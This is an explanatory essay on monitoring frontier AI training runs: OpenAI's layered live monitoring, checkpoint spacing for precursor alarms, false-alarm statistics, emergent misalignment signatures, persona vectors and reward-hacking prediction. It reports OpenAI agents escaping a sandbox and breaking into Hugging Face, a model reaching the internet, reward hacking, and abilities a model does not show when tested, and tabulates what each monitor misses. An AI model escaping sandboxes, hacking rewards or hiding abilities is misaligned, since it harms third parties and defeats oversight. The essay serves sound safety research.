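According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, based on perplexity and other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Because perplexity is calculated from the average loss, a skill that lowers the loss by 5 nats on one token in a thousand reduces perplexity by only about half a percent. A limit on perplexity could therefore slow general progress without detecting a rare, dangerous skill, so the other evaluations would have to detect it.

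### Watching what the model does

OpenAI already runs live monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, beginning with probes of the model's activations and ending with automated investigation, after which people respond. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an earlier version, in which classifiers inspected the activations at every token the model produced and passed possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggested that the model had crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams had another 30 minutes to show that the alert was false; otherwise, they were supposed to pause the activity. The system added an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitored.

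In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That September, a model in training reached the internet through a faulty network setting. The live monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

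The replay is the weaker evidence, because OpenAI built the expanded system after the incident and knew what to look for. But in both cases the models could already escape when the alarms went off, and the alarms still left time to act. Prompt detection may therefore be enough for an ability that does harm only through a long series of actions. It is not enough if the first use does the damage, or if someone steals the model before it has used the ability.

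Prepared tests are incomplete, so developers also have to monitor a model's actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

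### The four-step loop

To act on a change in the model itself, a developer needs more than an alarm. Barez and colleagues set out four steps:

1. Monitor a chosen quantity at checkpoints, such as a metric for one capability or a progress measure.
2. Define its acceptable range in advance, along with the response if it leaves that range.
3. Intervene when it does, for instance by filtering the data, changing the regularisation, or returning to an earlier checkpoint and resuming with different settings.
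4. Re-evaluate the model, to check that the intervention has suppressed the capability and that further training does not bring it back.

They found no published system that carries out the whole loop at scale. Existing studies demonstrate single steps. OpenAI's live monitoring comes close to carrying out the first three steps, but it tracks the model's behavior rather than an ability as it forms.

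Setting the range is difficult because most internal measures have no natural danger level. A developer can decide in advance that a model must not pass a certain test, but nobody can say how low restricted loss can safely fall, or how far the LLC can safely rise, without having seen what happened at those values in earlier runs.

Restarting a run from an earlier checkpoint on similar data with the same settings only delays an unwanted capability, since many sudden changes recur at about the same point even when the batches differ. The best-developed change to make before resuming is to filter the data, but filtering works better before training than during it. Barez and colleagues describe Deep Ignorance, a project that trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove proxies for dangerous biological knowledge. The models did not acquire that knowledge, and later fine-tuning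 (further training on a smaller dataset) could not easily restore it. Whether such filtering remains effective and affordable for the largest models is unknown.

Removing data can also have side effects. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, deleting some people's personal information from the training data could increase how much the model memorised about other people. The last step therefore has to test more than the capability that triggered the intervention.

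Testing an intervention also requires a comparison, because abilities can fade without one. In the smallest Pythia model that Howe examined, the induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. If somebody had changed the data just before the fall, the change would have looked effective. Only a parallel run without the change could show whether it had any effect.

### How close together checkpoints need to be

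Howe's precursor appeared after a median of 84.3% of the steps to the event. A monitor can use it only if at least one checkpoint falls within the remaining 15.7%. Many developers of public models save early checkpoints at doubling intervals (after 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion tokens, for example), which spreads them evenly on a logarithmic axis. If the event is equally likely to fall anywhere on that axis, the chance that a checkpoint lands in the window is

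$$\log_2\frac{1}{0.843} \approx 0.25$$

In three runs out of four, the first checkpoint with the precursor would already have the capability. The chance of a checkpoint that has the precursor but not yet the capability is 16% with the latest precursor that Howe saw and 44% with the earliest.

More frequent checkpoints solve this at a modest cost:

| Each checkpoint comes at | Checkpoints from 1 billion to 1 trillion tokens | Chance that one lands in the window |
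|---|---|---|
| 2 times the previous one | 10 | 25% |
| 1.5 times | 18 | 42% |
| 1.25 times | 31 | 77% |
| 1.18 times | 42 | 100% |

A checkpoint at the end of the window comes too late to be useful as a warning. To be sure of having at least half the window left after a checkpoint, the developer needs to space checkpoints by a factor of about 1.09, which takes 81 checkpoints. Evenly spaced checkpoints can instead miss the window for early events. With one every 50 billion tokens, the interval of the broad evaluations in the Steerling-8B run, the window is longer than the gap between checkpoints only for events after about 320 billion tokens.

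In a run that processes text at a constant rate for 100 days, the precursor to an event on day 50 would appear on day 42, which leaves time for careful tests. For an event on day 5, the precursor would appear only about 19 hours ahead.

These figures may be too pessimistic. In the five Pythia models, the precursor triggered an alarm one to eight saved checkpoints before the event, and a lead of several checkpoints can't be an effect of coarse spacing. Events in larger models trained on natural text may therefore be detectable earlier than in Howe's small ones. The loss also did better in the Pythia models. With a threshold chosen in hindsight, it triggered an alarm one checkpoint before the event, and in one of the five models the precursor did so no earlier than the loss.

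A developer who waits for the behaviour itself to appear can also space tests too far apart. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an older forum post, pointed out that in-context learning had emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, and argued that some other risky change might need a threefold increase or less. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues followed formed within a single doubling of the training tokens, so the whole change could happen between two tests if a developer tested only once per doubling.

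### Watching a hundred capabilities

Howe's record of no false alarms on 33 negative runs is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 8.7%. That rate might be acceptable for one capability, but a developer who monitors 100 capabilities at the same rate should expect about nine false alarms in a run where none of the capabilities appears. If the alarms are independent, the chance of no false alarms in such a run is about one in 9,000. If five of the 100 capabilities do appear and all five set off their alarms, the other 95 will produce about eight false alarms, so only 38% of the alarms will be correct.

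To average one false alarm per run, each alarm needs a false-alarm rate of 1%. Demonstrating that rate with the same confidence takes about 300 clean negative runs for each capability. Showing that the chance of any false alarm in a run is below 5% would take about 5,800. No laboratory will train that many large models, and small models can substitute for them only if the alarm behaves the same way at both sizes.

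Real alarms would not be independent, because they all monitor the same network. A change in the learning rate might set off twenty at once. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but they come in bursts, which are harder to dismiss than single alarms.

How much false alarms matter depends on how people respond to them. If an alarm only leads to an extra test and a few more saved checkpoints, nine false ones in a long run do little harm. If each one stops the run, people will soon raise the thresholds or stop responding. Biderman and colleagues (2023), who studied how to forecast whether a model will memorise a given text, argued for catching as many cases as possible. As Barez and colleagues explain, a miss means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm only wastes a trial run that uses few resources. The same priority makes sense for a capability alarm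 as long as the first response also uses few resources.

### What does not carry over from small models

Howe lists the gaps between the experiments and use on a frontier model. The largest is that most capabilities of concern have no known precursors. Nobody has analyzed the ability to plan a cyberattack the way Olsson and colleagues analyzed the induction circuit, so even a better forecasting method would have no signal to work with.

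A frontier run also happens only once, so its developer has no group of seeds for setting an interval and no negative runs. Howe suggests building a library of negative runs, made in the same way as those in the experiments. Models trained on filtered data, such as those of the Deep Ignorance project, might serve this purpose, since an alarm for biological knowledge is false if it goes off in a model without that knowledge. The library should also include runs in which the precursor is useful for something else, the kind on which Howe's simpler alarm failed.

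Calibrating with smaller models relies on training runs resembling each other. Barez and colleagues cite van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who found that capabilities generally emerged at similar stages across seeds but that some runs differed substantially. A developer with a single run cannot tell in advance whether that run will be an exception.

Training recipes also change, often during the run. Howe's proportional rule allows for changes in the speed of learning, but it assumes that conditions stay the same throughout each run. OpenAI's safeguards include adjusting the graders that score the model's work and improving the models that supply rewards. Either could change how quickly the model learns and which internal signals go with which behaviour. Howe recommends retesting an alarm after any change that could alter the timing. If the change happens during a frontier run, retesting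 means making the same change in small models while the large run waits or continues without a tested alarm.

### An internal signature that did not hold up

Even a precursor or signature that someone has reported may not survive a second look. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model to become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, the starting point is earlier work by Turner and colleagues (2025), which they describe as having found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, with a matching change in direction inside the model's adapter. (An adapter is a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed.)

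Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters, on financial questions for which they had both risky and safe answers. They trained it on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and also in the opposite order. To look for the change in direction, they took the adapter's weights $v$ at three points and computed

$$c_t = \frac{(v_{t-5}-v_t)\cdot(v_{t+5}-v_t)}{\lVert v_{t-5}-v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+5}-v_t\rVert}$$

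The result is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they completely reverse direction. To measure behaviour, the researchers asked eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model judge the answers.

The model did become misaligned. The measure also spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the misalignment scores. The later phases had no such spike, and the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse. The size of the gradient gave no consistent signal either.

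Rao and colleagues' behavioural results give a second reason for caution. At first, training on 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through another round of risky data. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of this rapid and lasting recovery disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. Anyone who relied on the first result to monitor the model would have judged it safe because of a difference in length.

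Rao and colleagues tested one model and mostly one dataset, so their result does not show that the earlier signature was wrong. They also compare the spike from training with a single minimal adapter to misalignment scores from training with larger adapters throughout the network, which weakens the comparison. Their result is still a reason not to build a monitor on a signature from one set-up. The measure also could not give advance notice, because computing it requires the weights from five steps later.

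### Forecasts that need no precursor

Snell and colleagues (2024) predict emergence without searching for a mechanism, by fine-tuning small models on the task in question. According to Barez and colleagues, fine-tuning makes a capability emerge in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more fine-tuning data shifts the point of emergence further. Snell and colleagues fit a curve, which they call an emergence law, to this shift and extrapolate it to predict the point of emergence without fine-tuning. Using only small models, the method can predict whether a capability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

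A factor of four gives much more notice than the last sixth of the way to the event, and the forecast is available before the large run begins. However, the forecast is for a level of compute, not a training step. It also requires a task with enough training examples, which excludes capabilities that nobody has thought of. Using the method for a dangerous capability means deliberately creating small models that have it.

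A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery, malice or a tendency to invent facts, rather than a skill. Software can extract the vector from a plain-language description of the trait. Barez and colleagues report that personality changes during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along the matching vector. Developers can also project the training data onto the vector before fine-tuning to flag examples that would induce the trait. During fine-tuning, they can steer the model to limit it. In the view of Barez and colleagues, these methods cover every step of the loop for fine-tuning.

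The result from Rao and colleagues does not contradict this, because they measured the direction of the adapter's weights, not the model's activations. But a correlation with behaviour does not guarantee early warning. The trait-space alarm for emergent misalignment also tracked named traits, and it gave almost no early warning. The most useful part for a monitor may be the data check, which happens before any training.

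Reward hacking is a failure specific to reinforcement learning, in which the model finds a way to score well while the quality of its work falls. Abahana and colleagues (2026) compare successive checkpoints and sort the changes into four kinds: reward hacking, collapse (both the score and the quality fall), proxy under-alignment and disagreement between evaluators. Barez and colleagues report that a model fitted to signals from training predicts future reward hacking with an AUC of 0.82. The signals include the reward model's uncertainty, how far the trained model has drifted and how varied its outputs are.

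An AUC of 0.82 means that a randomly chosen case that leads to reward hacking scores higher than a randomly chosen case that does not 82% of the time. That is well above chance, but the score would make a poor alarm on its own. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of the hacking also flags about half of the harmless cases, and one that flags 5% of the harmless cases catches only about 36% of the hacking. The score would be more useful for deciding which checkpoints people should examine first.

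### What to combine

The sources of information fail in different ways, which is the main reason to use several:

| Part of the monitor | What it provides | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overall loss and benchmark scores | Faults, and changes that affect much of the data | Skills that matter for few tokens |
| Separate losses on a fixed, varied set of tokens | Sudden changes that nobody has named | Skills absent from the set, and new methods that give the same output |
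| A general measure, such as prediction entropy | A reason to look more closely | Which capability changed, and changes that overlap |
| Precursor alarms | Notice before a known capability | Capabilities that form in an unknown way |
| Prepared tests at closely spaced checkpoints | Whether the model can do a particular thing now | Anything without a test, and abilities the model doesn't show when tested |
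| Live monitoring of actions | Harmful conduct, within minutes | Abilities the model has not yet used |

The response should depend on how reliable the signal is. An unexplained jump in the per-token losses or in a general measure justifies saving more checkpoints and running the existing tests early, but not stopping the run. In the comparison of 53 general measures, even the best performed worse when transitions overlapped, as they probably do in a large model. A precursor alarm is more specific, so it can justify preparing a particular test and restricting access to the model until the result is in. A failed capability test or a confirmed escape is a reason to pause. The developer has to settle these responses before the run, because once it starts there will be pressure to explain away an inconvenient alarm.

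Forecasts from small models should also be made before the run, because they help developers decide which capabilities to test and roughly when to expect them. Persona vectors and the reward-hacking predictor are more useful after pre-training.

All of this monitoring could still miss a skill that mattered for few tokens, had no known precursor and no test, and stayed unused during training. Closely spaced checkpoints would help if the skill were discovered later. The developer could use them to find out when it formed and what changed beforehand, then build an alarm to test on the next run.
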